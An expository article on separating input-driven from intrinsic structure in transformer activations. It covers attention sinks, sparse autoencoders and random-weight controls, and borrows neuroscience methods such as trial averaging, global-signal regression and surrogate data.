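# Separating input-driven computation from intrinsic activity when interpreting neural network internals

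## What counts as input-driven and what counts as intrinsic

Interpretability researchers study which parts of a neural network respond to what, and how those parts combine to produce an output. They typically find structure, such as a unit that is active on French text or a dozen units that tend to be active on the same words. This structure can come from regularities in the text or images the researcher fed in, from something the network learned in training, or from the way engineers wired the network before training. The measurements can look much the same in all these cases, but they support very different conclusions.

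Structure in a network's activity is *input-driven* if it changes when the input changes, measured over a stated set of inputs. It is *intrinsic* if the network produces it whatever the input. Neuroscientists have a related problem, since a brain is active even when no one presents a stimulus, and interpretability researchers have borrowed some of their vocabulary. The first definition is fairly clear, but the second covers at least four different things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

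### From tokens to activations

The transformer is the type of network behind today's language models. Software first cuts a text into tokens, words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of about 50,000 entries. The network looks up a vector for each token (a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. It also needs a record of word order. Some designs add a position vector to each token's vector, while many recent ones use rotary position encoding, which rotates certain vectors inside the network by an angle that depends on position. Activations are the numbers the network computes for a particular input. Weights are the numbers set by training, and they stay the same from one input to the next.

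A layer does not overwrite the vectors it receives. It computes something from them and adds the result. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total at each token position the residual stream: the token's original vector plus everything that the layers so far have added to it. A typical layer has a feed-forward block, which handles each position separately, and a set of attention heads, which move information between positions. With $x_j$ for the residual stream at position $j$, one head adds the following at position $i$:

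$$\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

The attention weight $A_{ij}$ is how much position $i$ reads from position $j$. These weights are positive and sum to one, and the network computes them afresh for each input by comparing a "query" vector from position $i$ with a "key" vector from position $j$. The matrix $W_{OV}$ is part of the network's learned weights and determines what the head copies, which is separate from where it reads. The condition $j \le i$ means that no position reads from later text. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a score for every possible next token.

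Single numbers in the residual stream rarely mean much, so researchers look for directions in it. Their most common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small additional network that learns to approximate an activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. *From Noise to Narrative* (Suresh, Joseph and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula $x \approx \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i + b$, where $x$ is the activation, the $d_i$ are the dictionary's directions, the coefficients $f_i(x)$ are zero or positive, and $b$ is a constant. Its dictionary for a vision transformer with 768 numbers per position has 49,152 entries. A penalty during training keeps most coefficients at zero for any given activation. Each dictionary entry is called a latent, and the average number of latents active at once is called the L0. Researchers usually interpret a latent by collecting the inputs that activate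 it most and asking what they have in common, and many then treat the latent as a concept.

### Why a transformer has no resting state

A transformer computes only when it is given input tokens, and the computation ends when the last layer has produced its scores. The same tokens and weights give the same activations, apart from small rounding differences between runs. (A chatbot's replies vary because software draws each next token at random from the predicted probabilities, after the network has computed them.) A transformer therefore has no equivalent of a brain's background activity between stimuli, or of the variation in a brain's response when an experimenter repeats a stimulus. An empty prompt doesn't produce such activity either. Many models place a special start token before any text, and that token is also an input.

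When researchers write about a transformer's resting state, they mean something different from a brain's resting state. In *Transformer Connectomics*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) apply brain-network methods to attention heads and stress that only the methods carry over. They made their resting-state recording of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, by running it on a fixed sample of 100,000 tokens of varied text. The model is at rest only in the sense that nobody chose a task, and every activation in the recording is a response to text.

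### Four senses of "intrinsic"

The simplest sense of "intrinsic" is *constant*, meaning that part of the activation is the same for every input. Biases (fixed numbers that a layer adds to any input), position encodings and start tokens all contribute to it. Since no position reads from later text, a start token has exactly the same activations whatever follows it. Ordinary first tokens are nearly constant too. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that, from a certain layer on, the first token's state points in almost the same direction for all inputs. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) explains how this happens in Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks add extreme values to a few entries of a few tokens' vectors. Each later block first rescales its input to a standard length, which leaves the extreme entries dominant and shrinks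 the rest to almost nothing. For these tokens, the later blocks therefore receive a nearly constant vector, which is in effect an extra set of parameters.

Many heads put most of their attention on such a token, a pattern called an attention sink. For GPT-2, *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the sink to a learned bias in the queries, the way the first feed-forward block processes the position encoding, and structure in the key weights. Disrupting any of these weakens, removes or moves the sink.

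*Learned* structure is what trained weights impose on any input, including noise. The activations may differ between inputs, but they draw on the same repertoire. Suresh and colleagues gave a trained vision transformer 1.3 million images of pure random noise and trained SAEs only on the resulting activations. They then looked up which natural photographs activated the latents most. For many latents, the top sixteen photographs had closely related labels, although noise contains no such themes. Because this check used natural images, they could account for some of the coherence. The researchers therefore also added some of the latents' directions to the activations of unrelated images, which in some cases switched the network's label to the latent's theme. Noise inputs alone still can't separate the effects of training from those of the wiring.

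That second contribution is *architectural*, meaning structure that comes from the network's design whatever its weights. For example, all heads in a layer read the same residual stream, and Li, Han and colleagues attribute the strong correlations between same-layer heads in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M to this shared input. The two models have the same shape but different training. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, ran random tokens through untrained transformers with random weights and found that the models predicted some next tokens much more often than others. In one small model, the most common prediction came up 58.5 times as often as expected by chance.

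"With any weights" needs qualifying, though. In a larger model with 1.2 billion parameters, one random seed favoured token 23062 at every text length and another favoured token 20694, so the architecture explains why there is a favourite, while the random draw of weights determines which token it is. The size of the effect also depends on the model's design. The top token accounted for up to 10.2% of predictions in the large GPT-2-style model, but never more than 0.09% in a small LLaMA-style one.

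*Self-sustained* activity, the sense of "intrinsic" closest to the neuroscientist's, continues after the input stops, which requires a loop. Recurrent networks have one because they feed their own state back at each step. A language model generating text has one too, because each token it produces becomes part of its next input. A single pass through a transformer has no loop. Loops also make analysis harder. In simulations with *BRAID* (2025), a method for modelling neural and behavioural data, models that ignored the input or assumed linear dynamics recovered the system's own dynamics less accurately.

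The four senses can overlap because they don't all describe the same property. "Constant" describes how an activation behaves across inputs, "learned" and "architectural" where structure came from, and "self-sustained" what happens over time. GPT-2's query bias, for example, is both constant and learned, while a latent that noise activates can be learned without being constant.

### A head that always reads the previous token

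The senses can also mix within one component. In a small two-layer transformer, Elhage and colleagues found a head that attends mainly to the token just before the current one. Suppose, to simplify, that it attends to nothing else. Then $A_{i,i-1} = 1$ at every position in every text, so the attention pattern is intrinsic in the constant sense. The head's output, $W_{OV}\, x_{i-1}$, is input-driven because it changes whenever the previous token changes. The matrix $W_{OV}$ is learned, and the restriction to earlier positions is architectural. Whether the head appears fixed or responsive therefore depends on whether one records its attention patterns or its outputs.

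Real heads are less tidy. The head in the two-layer model also gave some attention to the current token and to the one two back. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (Urrutia, Salas et al., 2025) gives a definition that allows for degrees. A head acts positionally on an input if rearranging the contents of the earlier positions leaves its attention scores unchanged, and symbolically if the scores move along with the contents. The result depends on the input as well as the head. If all earlier positions happen to produce the same key vector, every head of the usual form acts positionally, whatever it does on normal text. The definition also keeps the current token fixed, so a perfectly positional head may still have different attention patterns for different current tokens.

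An attention head may also add nearly constant content in an amount that depends on the input. Elhage and colleagues describe induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. If there is no earlier occurrence, these heads attend to the first token and contribute almost nothing. On text without repetition, this looks like constant behavior, but it is a response to the absence of a match. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, cites measurements showing that what heads copy from sink tokens points in much the same direction at every position. The measurements used cosine similarity, which ignores size, so the amount copied could still vary with the input.

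### Why activations do not split into two parts

In a non-linear network, there is no single correct way to split each activation into an intrinsic part and an input-driven part, because how much the fixed part adds depends on the input. For example, a unit might output $\max(0, x + 1)$, where $x$ comes from the input and 1 is the bias. When $x = 2$, removing the bias lowers the output from 3 to 2, so the bias contributes 1. It contributes 0.5 when $x = -0.5$ and nothing when $x = -3$.

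Attention has the same problem. If the vector at each position is a content part $e$ plus a position part $p$, the score between positions $i$ and $j$ is

$$(e_i + p_i)^\top M (e_j + p_j) = e_i^\top M e_j + e_i^\top M p_j + p_i^\top M e_j + p_i^\top M p_j$$

where $M$ combines the query and key weights. The last term is free of content, but the two middle ones belong to neither side, and the step that turns scores into attention weights then mixes all four. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Geometric Space for Topological Alignment*, define the stimulus-independent part of a head as the attention it would produce from position information alone. That is a reasonable choice, but still a choice. With rotary encoding it isn't directly available, because the rotation acts on the content vectors and leaves no separate $p$ to keep. For those models the authors substituted position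 vectors from other networks.

Researchers can force a clean split between input-driven and intrinsic computation by recording the attention patterns on an input and holding them fixed. Elhage and colleagues point out that a simplified transformer made only of attention layers then becomes linear in its tokens, and its output is a sum of separate contributions. But the split is valid only for that input, because the fixed patterns came from it.

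Even for a linear unit, the split between constant and varying parts depends on the set of inputs used to measure it, called the reference distribution. A unit that outputs $2x + 1$ has a constant term of 1, but over a set of inputs where $x$ averages 3, its average output is 7, and a researcher who subtracts averages will report 7 as the constant part. Statisticians meet the same dependence when they break a function into separate effects. *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (2026) notes that the breakdown is unique only once the reference distribution is fixed. That distribution can be a large corpus or, as *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) sets out, a single baseline input.

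The labels "constant" and "input-driven" are incomplete unless the researcher specifies the inputs. For example, a latent that is active on all English text is constant over an English corpus but input-driven over a multilingual one. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) reports that the apparent meaning of neuron 221 in the last layer of the language model BERT changed with the dataset. The sentences that activated it most in a set of Quora questions suggested an interpretation related to song titles. The top sentences from Wikipedia had nothing to do with song titles, and those from a corpus of books suggested a third interpretation.

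### Claims that depend on the source

People often claim that training taught a network some concept because its latents are easy to interpret. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that standard automatic scores for how well explanations fit latents do not distinguish trained transformers from random ones. A good score could therefore reflect structure that comes from the data and the architecture, so a claim about learning needs further evidence.

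Other claims are about what a network computes. If a simple classifier can recover a fact about the world from activations, such as roughly where a city lies, the network may have built a model of geography, or the information may already be in the statistics of the words. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) tests for the second possibility by predicting the activations from static word vectors, which are the same for a word in every context, and checking what a classifier can still recover from the remainder. An essay from Apollo Research, *activation space interpretability may be doomed*, describes a more extreme possibility. Suppose a network receives pairs $(x, y)$ that always lie on some intricate curve, but processes the two numbers as if they were unrelated. The curve will still appear in the activations, but it is input-driven, because it comes from the data and no computation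 in the network uses it.

The opposite mistake is to take an active latent as proof that the input contains the matching concept. When Suresh and colleagues shuffled the words of ordinary texts, the number of active latents in a small language model rose, by an average of 81 in the most affected layer. Someone who monitors a model through a weapons latent could therefore get an alarm from garbled text that doesn't mention weapons.

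## How neuroscience separates spontaneous from evoked activity

Neuroscientists call brain activity *evoked* if a stimulus causes it, and *spontaneous* if it occurs without a controlled stimulus. Spontaneous activity is easy to record in principle, because the experimenter can turn off the stimulus and keep measuring. But it continues when the stimulus returns, so every recorded response mixes the two. Separating them requires an assumption about how they combine.

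### Averaging over trials

The standard approach is to present the same stimulus many times and average the responses. If the response on trial $k$ is $r_k(t) = s(t) + n_k(t)$, where $s$ is the same on every trial and $n_k$ has zero mean and is uncorrelated across trials, then the average over $K$ trials approaches $s$. The remaining contribution from $n_k$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$, so 34 trials reduce it to about a sixth of its original size. This works whatever $n_k$ consists of, so researchers cannot infer what $n_k$ is from how well the averaging worked. They often assumed it was random interference.

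Arieli, Sterkin and colleagues (1996), in *Dynamics of Ongoing Activity*, studied the ongoing activity that averaging removes. They stained a small area of visual cortex in six anesthetized cats with a voltage-sensitive dye and recorded from it with a 12-by-12 grid of light sensors. An electrode recorded the local electrical field and the firing of two neurons. In each of 35 sessions they showed a moving grating 34 times, and the variation between responses was at least as large as the response itself. At one site, activity 42 milliseconds into the response correlated at 0.9 with activity just before the response began. The relation was significant in every session for the optical signal, in 31 for the electrical field and in 24 for the firing of single neurons.

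They then predicted individual trials by adding the average response to a single snapshot of the activity just before the response. The predictions matched the recorded patterns well for tens of milliseconds, even though the patterns looked very different from trial to trial. Activity also drifted away from the snapshot at about the same rate before and after the response began, as it should if the stimulus adds a fixed response and doesn't change the ongoing activity. This is better evidence than a high correlation with the snapshot, since any slowly changing signal resembles its own recent past.

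Simple addition is only an approximation, though. The optical signal pools many neurons, which tends to make their combined behavior look linear. Arieli and colleagues expected larger deviations from linearity in single neurons, because a neuron fires only when its input passes a threshold.

### Signal and noise correlations

Repeated trials also make it possible to split the correlation between two neurons. Let $r_i$ be the response of neuron $i$ on a given trial and $\bar r_i(s)$ its average response to stimulus $s$. The covariance of two neurons over all trials and stimuli is then

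$$\operatorname{Cov}(r_i, r_j) = \operatorname{Cov}_s\big(\bar r_i(s), \bar r_j(s)\big) + \mathbb{E}_s\big[\operatorname{Cov}(r_i, r_j \mid s)\big]$$

The first term measures whether the neurons prefer the same stimuli. Dividing it by the standard deviations of the two sets of averages gives the *signal correlation*. The second term measures whether the neurons fluctuate together while the stimulus stays the same, and scaling it gives the *noise correlation*.

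Signal and noise correlations can have opposite signs. Suppose neuron 1 responds on average with 2 to stimulus A and 6 to stimulus B, while neuron 2 responds with 6 to A and 2 to B. On each trial, the neurons are either both 1 above or both 1 below their averages for that stimulus. The signal correlation is −1 and the noise correlation is +1. The signal covariance is −4 and the noise covariance is 1, so the total covariance is −3, and each neuron has a total variance of 5. A researcher who ignored the stimulus labels would therefore report a correlation of −0.6, which matches neither the signal correlation nor the noise correlation.

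With few trials, the averages still contain some noise, so the estimated signal covariance is too high by the noise covariance divided by the number of trials per stimulus. Researchers can avoid this by computing one neuron's averages from half of the trials and the other neuron's from the other half. A related check pairs neuron 1's response on each trial with neuron 2's response on a different trial of the same stimulus, so any remaining correlation comes from the stimulus.

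### When the noise follows the animal's movements

"Noise" here means everything that the stimulus doesn't determine, which can include a lot of orderly activity. One team recorded about 11,000 neurons at a time in the visual cortex of mice that were free to run on a floating ball, either in darkness or in front of a gray screen. To find out how much of this spontaneous activity was more than independent noise in each neuron, they divided the neurons into two groups, found patterns in one group that rose and fell with patterns in the other, and tested whether the match held on separate stretches of the recording. The groups shared 97% of the variance in the strongest pattern and 67% across the strongest 128 patterns.

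Sixteen measures of facial movement, recorded by a camera, predicted 31% of the shared variance, about twice as much as running speed, pupil size and whisker movement together. Without the camera, the researchers would have had to count all of this as spontaneous. The remaining two thirds could reflect movements that the camera didn't capture, or internal states such as motivation.

The team then alternated blocks of natural images with blocks of gray screen. The activity patterns that carried information about the images were almost entirely separate from those related to behavior, overlapping in only one dimension. Behavior-related activity continued when an image appeared, much as Arieli and colleagues would have predicted. Within the image-related patterns, responses to the same image differed mainly in strength, as if the whole response were multiplied by a different factor on each trial.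 Subtracting activity recorded before the stimulus can't remove this scaling. A model based on it accounted for 89% of the variance in the image-related patterns.

### Spontaneous activity as a learned prior

If spontaneous activity is more than noise, it might reflect something the brain has learned. Neurons in visual cortex each respond best to edges of a particular orientation, so a grating evokes a characteristic pattern of activity across the cortical surface, called an orientation map. In 2003 Kenet and colleagues reported that similar patterns appear spontaneously in the visual cortex of anesthetized cats.

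Berkes and colleagues (2011), in *Spontaneous cortical activity reveals hallmarks of an optimal internal model of the environment*, tested a more specific theory. It assumes that the cortex infers the causes $y$ of an image $x$, and that activity at any moment is a random sample from the causes it considers likely. Evoked activity is then a sample from the posterior $p(y \mid x)$, the probabilities of the causes given the image. Without an image, all that remains is the prior $p(y)$, the cortex's expectation before it sees anything. Probability theory relates the two:

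$$\int p(y \mid x)\, p(x)\, dx = p(y)$$

The equation holds if $p(x)$ is the probability that the cortex's internal model assigns to each image. If that model has adapted to the natural world, the distribution of evoked activity, averaged over natural scenes, should match the distribution of spontaneous activity.

*Evidence of statistically optimal inference and learning in the visual cortex*, an earlier abstract by the same group, describes the measurement. The researchers recorded from 14 awake ferrets aged 29 to 151 days, with 16 electrodes each, while the animals watched a film or sat in darkness. They divided time into 2-millisecond bins and noted which electrodes registered firing in each, which gives $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ possible patterns. They compared the pattern frequencies in the two conditions, $P$ and $Q$, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_w P(w) \log \frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}$,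 which is zero only if the frequencies are identical. In mature animals the divergence was under 1.5% of the minimum number of bits needed to encode the activity, and it fell with visual experience.

A close match is not enough, because the equation would also hold for a cortex that ignored its input, where $p(y \mid x)$ would equal $p(y)$ for every image. The 2011 paper's better argument is that the growing similarity was specific to natural scenes. A cortex that ignored its input would match equally well for any stimulus.

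*Population Rate Dynamics and Multineuron Firing Patterns in Sensory Cortex* (2012), by Okun and colleagues, offers a simpler explanation. In anesthetized rats and cats, the frequencies of firing patterns depended mostly on the population's overall activity, and much less on which neurons fired together. Two recordings that alternate between quiet and busy periods in the same way will contain similar numbers of patterns in which almost none or almost all of the neurons fire, whether or not the cortex has learned anything about natural scenes. Simulated networks with fixed random connections, equivalent to a random-weight control in artificial network research, behaved similarly. This result undermines the inference that matching patterns reflect learned intrinsic structure.

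The mouse recordings support this objection. The main patterns of spontaneous activity contained 23% of the image-related variance, but 86% of that lay along one dimension, in which most neurons became more or less active together. Population rate could also be involved in the ferrets' development, since the timing of their spontaneous activity changes with age. In young awake ferrets, correlations extend over several hundred milliseconds. Berkes and colleagues reported that the match came from correlations between electrodes and could not be explained by stable firing rates alone. But a shared population rate also produces correlations between electrodes, so their result doesn't rule out that explanation. A suitable null model would preserve each neuron's average rate and the number of neurons active in every time bin, but scramble which neurons are active together.

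Even a real match between spontaneous and evoked activity would not show which of the two had changed. In ferrets whose eyes have just opened, images evoke patterns that differ from spontaneous ones, and experience then aligns the two. In a computational model that accompanies this finding, new visual inputs adapt to existing recurrent circuits, so spontaneous activity need not have copied the visual world. *Embedding stochastic dynamics of the environment in spontaneous activity by prediction-based plasticity* (Asabuki and Clopath, 2025) still uses the idea of a learned prior, and proposes learning rules through which a simulated network could acquire one.

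### Correlations in the resting brain

Studies of whole human brains mostly use functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen in small volumes called voxels. The signal follows neural activity with a delay of several seconds, and a single voxel can pool the activity of thousands of neurons. *Functional connectivity in the motor cortex of resting human brain* (1995), by Biswal and colleagues, recorded 512 functional MRI images of the resting brain, one every 250 milliseconds. The researchers had already located the motor areas by asking people to move their hands. At rest, fluctuations slower than 0.1 cycles per second in these areas correlated strongly with each other and with those in several other regions involved in movement.

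*History of Functional Connectivity*, in Andy's Brain Book, describes how the researchers correlated the time course of a "seed" region in the left motor cortex with that of every other voxel. The resulting map overlapped strongly with the map of areas active during hand movement. Neuroscientists call such correlations *functional connectivity*, although two regions can correlate without any direct connection.

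Some brain regions reliably become less active when people start a task, and it was unclear whether something had activated them beforehand. In 2001, Raichle and colleagues used measurements of how much of the available oxygen the tissue extracts to argue that these regions are at their baseline during rest. They called this a default mode of brain function. Later work found that the regions also fluctuate together, and they became known as the default mode network. Uddin (2020) reports in *Bring the noise* that resting-state fMRI had produced more than 12,000 publications. The networks found at rest resemble those that tasks activate, and they are distinctive enough to identify individual people.

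Breathing, heartbeat and head movement also affect many voxels at once, however, and can create correlations between regions that share no information. Suppose two regions have equal variance, and a fraction $w$ of it is neural signal. If the neural signals have correlation $\rho_s$ and the interference has correlation $\rho_n$, the measured correlation is

$$r = w\,\rho_s + (1 - w)\,\rho_n$$

If the neural signals are unrelated and $\rho_n = 0.5$, two regions with good recordings ($w = 0.8$) show a correlation of 0.1, while two with poor recordings ($w = 0.2$) show 0.4. Meschke, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and colleagues make this point in *Model connectivity* about fMRI, where recording quality varies across the brain. A functional connectivity map therefore partly reflects where the recordings are poor.

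### Removing the global signal

One way to reduce shared interference is to remove whatever the whole brain has in common. In global-signal regression, the researcher averages all $N$ voxels to get $g(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i x_i(t)$, estimates how strongly each voxel follows that average, and subtracts the fitted part:

$$x_i'(t) = x_i(t) - \beta_i\, g(t), \qquad \beta_i = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(x_i, g)}{\operatorname{Var}(g)}$$

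After this step, researchers found that the default mode network was anticorrelated with the networks active during attention-demanding tasks. Some took this as evidence that the networks compete.

Murphy and colleagues objected in 2009 that the procedure itself produces negative correlations. The $\beta_i$ average exactly 1, so if every time course has mean zero, the corrected signals add up to zero at every moment. The covariances of any voxel with all voxels, including itself, must then also add up to zero:

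$$\sum_{j \neq i} \operatorname{Cov}(x_i', x_j') = -\operatorname{Var}(x_i')$$

Every voxel that still varies must therefore have negative covariance with some others. This effect weakens as the number of independent groups grows. A thousand unrelated voxels of equal variance would have correlations of about −0.001, too small to notice. But if half the voxels share one time course $a$ and the other half share an unrelated one $b$ of equal variance, the first half becomes $(a-b)/2$ and the second $(b-a)/2$, so two unrelated networks appear perfectly anticorrelated.

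In the same year, Fox and colleagues defended the procedure. They accepted the mathematical constraint but argued that some characteristics of the anticorrelated networks did not follow from it and probably had a biological basis. Both sides can be right, because the constraint fixes only the sum of the covariances, not which regions become negatively correlated. Because of the constraint, though, a negative correlation after regression is poor evidence that two regions oppose each other unless it also appears without the regression.

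The global signal may also contain useful information. Uddin cites recordings in macaques and rats that link it to neural activity, and studies in people that link it to individual differences in behavior. But removing it reduces artifacts from many sources, so researchers haven't abandoned the practice.

### Correlating one person with another

If many people hear the same story, the story is one thing their brain activity has in common. *Inter-subject functional correlation*, which Simony and colleagues used in 2016 to study the default mode network during storytelling, takes advantage of this. Let the activity of region $i$ in person $a$ be $x_i^a(t) = s_i(t) + u_i^a(t)$, where $s_i$ is the response that all listeners share and $u_i^a$ is everything particular to that person. If the $u$ terms are unrelated between people and to the shared response, then for two different people

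$$\operatorname{Cov}(x_i^a, x_j^b) = \operatorname{Cov}(s_i, s_j)$$

The researcher correlates activity in region $i$ of one person with the average activity in region $j$ of everyone else, repeats this for each person, and averages the results. Spontaneous activity, breathing and head movement do not contribute to the covariance. They still add to the variances in the denominator, so noisy recordings push the correlation toward zero instead of inflating it. The expected correlation between people who are resting separately is zero.

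The method keeps only responses that are locked to the stimulus and similar across people. If a listener understands the story differently, or a little later than others, their response contributes to $u$ even though the story caused it. The method also keeps some unwanted signals, such as those produced when a tense passage makes everyone hold their breath.

Meschke and colleagues studied people listening to stories. They predicted each brain region's activity from features of the story, such as which words occur together, and grouped regions whose activity depended on the same features. The 12 networks found this way predicted brain activity better than 14 found by ordinary functional connectivity, with the average correlation between prediction and data higher by 0.08. However, the test used the same kind of predictive model that had produced the 12 networks, which gave them an advantage.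 The method also misses responses to any feature the researcher leaves out.

### Making surrogate data

To test whether a correlation or a network exceeds chance, researchers compare it with *surrogate data*, altered copies of the recording that lack the structure in question. The copies must be realistic in other ways, such as how slowly the signal varies, because slow signals often correlate by accident. If two unrelated series have 1,000 time points each, and each point has a correlation of 0.95 with the one before, they contain only about as much independent information as 51 points. Accidental correlations of 0.14 are then typical, compared with 0.03 for independent points. Shuffling the time points would remove the slowness from the copies, so almost any correlation in the real recording would look significant.

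| Surrogate | What it keeps | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Phase randomization, separately for each series | mean, variance and autocorrelation of each series | correlations between series, timing of events, shape of the distribution |
| Phase randomization, with the same phase changes for all series | the above, plus correlations between series | timing of events and structure beyond pairwise correlations |
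| Circular shift | each series, apart from one artificial join | alignment between series |
| Degree-preserving rewiring | number of connections of each node | clusters, modules and specific connections |
| Maximum-entropy surrogates | average activity, and covariances across times, units and conditions | everything that these don't imply |

*Phase randomization* uses the Fourier transform, which rewrites a series as a sum of waves, each with a size and a phase (its position in time). The researcher keeps the sizes, draws new random phases and adds up the waves to make a surrogate series. A series' autocorrelation, its resemblance to delayed copies of itself, depends only on the sizes, so the surrogate is exactly as slow as the original. However, the surrogate's values tend toward a bell curve, so the activity of a neuron that is usually silent and occasionally fires in bursts becomes a signal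 that fluctuates around its average and may go below zero.

A *circular shift* avoids this problem. The researcher moves one series by a random number of steps and puts whatever falls off the end back at the start. The mouse team used random time shifts to show that its pairs of neurons had a wider spread of correlations than chance would produce. The shift must be longer than the period over which the signal resembles itself. The method also assumes that the recording's statistical properties stay similar throughout. If all neurons become steadily more active during a session, shifting one series misaligns this trend, so the shifted copies understate the correlations that the trend alone creates.

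*Degree-preserving rewiring* applies to networks, such as those researchers build by connecting every pair of regions whose correlation exceeds a threshold. The procedure picks two connections at random, say A–B and C–D, and replaces them with A–D and C–B, unless either already exists. After many swaps, every region still has the same number of connections, but to different regions.

Rewiring is a weak control for correlation networks, because using correlations as connections tends to produce triangles. If A and B have a correlation of 0.9, and so do B and C, then A and C must have a correlation of at least 0.62. Rewiring ignores this constraint and can produce networks that no set of signals could generate. A finding that the brain is "more clustered than a rewired network" may therefore reflect only the use of correlations. Rebuilding the network from phase-randomized or shifted signals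 avoids this problem, because the surrogate goes through the same steps as the data.

Elsayed and Cunningham introduced *maximum-entropy surrogates* in 2017 to test claims about whole populations of neurons, such as the claim that activity in motor cortex rotates through a particular set of patterns during a movement. The researcher starts with a three-way table of activity by neuron, time and experimental condition. From this table, the researcher measures the average activity and three sets of covariances, which describe the similarity among neurons, among time points and among conditions. The method then draws artificial recordings from the highest-entropy, or most random, probability distribution with those properties. If activity rotates as much in these recordings as in the real one, smooth activity and overlapping neural responses are enough to explain the rotation.

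### What the methods need in an artificial network

Trial averaging and noise correlations require responses that vary across repeated trials. In a deterministic network, repeated trials give identical responses, so the noise covariance is zero and the noise correlation is undefined because it divides zero by zero. All correlation across inputs is then signal correlation. A researcher can create variation, for example by placing the same sentence after many different opening paragraphs, but the "noise" then consists of responses to those paragraphs, and its size depends on which ones the researcher chose. Some of the variability in a brain may also have deterministic causes. Hartmann, Lazar and colleagues (2015), in *Where's the Noise?*, reproduced key features of neural variability in a recurrent network that contained no randomness.

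Comparing spontaneous with evoked activity requires a condition without input, which a transformer doesn't have. Random tokens are a poor substitute in the test by Berkes and colleagues, because the theory concerns the inputs a system has learned to treat as probable, and a language model assigns random tokens low probability. Text that the model generates from only a start token would be closer, since it is a sample from the model's learned distribution. The objection about population rate would still apply, so the researcher would also have to check whether the match goes beyond the overall level of activity.

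Networks trained from different random seeds can serve as the subjects for inter-subject correlation. Researchers can match regions across brains by their shared anatomy, but unit 5 in one network has no particular relation to unit 5 in another, so researchers have to match units by their behavior. The matching must use different inputs from the final correlation, or it will create some of the agreement itself. These networks have no spontaneous activity to remove, so the method instead removes responses peculiar to one seed. The responses that remain can come from the input, the shared training data, or the shared architecture.

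Global-signal regression can be applied to neural networks without special requirements, but it has the same side effect there. Using it to remove the input effect shared by all attention heads in a layer would force some of the corrected heads to be negatively correlated. Some networks already have the same constraint built in. GPT-2's normalization step subtracts the average over all entries of a vector, so the entries always sum to zero before the learned rescaling.

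Time-based surrogate methods need an ordered series whose statistics stay similar throughout. Token positions provide an order, but the first token often has extreme activations, and a long recording usually joins many unrelated documents. A circular shift across document boundaries can align one document's first token with the middle of another. Swapping whole documents of equal length between units avoids this, because every activation keeps its position in the text. Phase randomization works poorly for sparse autoencoder latents because they are zero most of the time and never negative. Maximum-entropy surrogates need texts of equal length to fill their three-way table, and a few extreme activations can dominate the covariances that these surrogates preserve. Rewiring works on any network of connections, but it has the same weakness when applied to correlations.

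## Match the control to the claim and test against it

Researchers can erase everything an artificial network has learned and repeat the experiment, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. They can also give the network any input, including noise. By doing both, they can check whether structure comes from the input, from training or from the architecture.

### Crossing weights with inputs

The basic design has four cells. The researcher runs the same analysis on the trained network and on a random-weight control, which has the same architecture but untrained or re-randomized weights. Each network receives both real inputs and null inputs, which lack the content the claim is about.

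| Weights | Inputs | What a finding here shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Real | The structure exists | Whether it comes from the input, training, the architecture or the analysis |
| Trained | Null | The missing content isn't necessary | Whether it comes from training, the architecture or the analysis |
| Random | Real | Training isn't necessary | Whether it comes from the input, the architecture or the analysis |
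| Random | Null | Neither training nor the missing content is necessary | Whether it comes from the architecture, the analysis or something the null inputs still contain |

A finding that appears only with trained weights and real inputs depends on both. A learned response to content should show this pattern, although the pattern doesn't show what the network uses the response for. If the finding also appears when the trained network receives noise, but never in random networks, it is learned and intrinsic. If it appears in both networks on real text and in neither on noise, it is input-driven, and the architecture passes it on without any training. Structure that appears in all four combinations of weights and inputs may come from the architecture or from the analysis. For example, global-signal regression forces negative correlations on its data, and these would appear with any weights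 and any inputs.

Controls weaken many findings without eliminating them, so the researcher has to compare effect sizes. Suppose a probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) predicts whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. With the trained network, its accuracy is 90% on normal sentences and 75% on shuffled ones. With random weights, it is 70% on both. Training the network therefore adds 20 percentage points on normal sentences but only 5 on shuffled ones, so 15 of the 20 points depend on word order. If the researcher had run only the random-weight control on normal sentences, they would have found the 20-point gain but not how much of it depends on word order.

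The researcher should repeat the whole analysis in each cell, including any fitting. An SAE fitted to the trained network's activations will fit a random network badly just because the two networks use different directions. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* fits new SAEs in three of the four cells: trained weights on text, initial weights on text, and trained weights with Gaussian noise in place of the token embeddings (the tokens' original vectors). The missing cell, random weights with noise, would show how high a score the SAE and scoring procedure produce by themselves.

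### What each control keeps and destroys

Each kind of null input and each way of randomizing a network keeps some properties of the original and destroys others. A control can only test claims about the properties it destroys.

| Control | What it keeps | What it destroys | Claim it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise in pixels | Image size, position of each patch | Objects, edges, correlations between neighboring pixels | The structure depends on what the image shows |
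| Gaussian noise in embeddings | Text length, positions | Token identity, including the link between repeats of a token | The structure depends on which tokens the network reads |
| Uniformly random tokens | Real embeddings, text length | Token frequencies, topic, order | The structure depends on the statistics of natural text |
| Tokens drawn by frequency | Overall token frequencies, text length | Topic, order, which words occur together | The structure depends on more than how common the tokens are |
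| Shuffled words | The words of each text, and so most of its topic | Word order, grammar | The structure depends on word order |
| Empty prompt | Start token, any fixed template | All other content, text length | The structure needs content |
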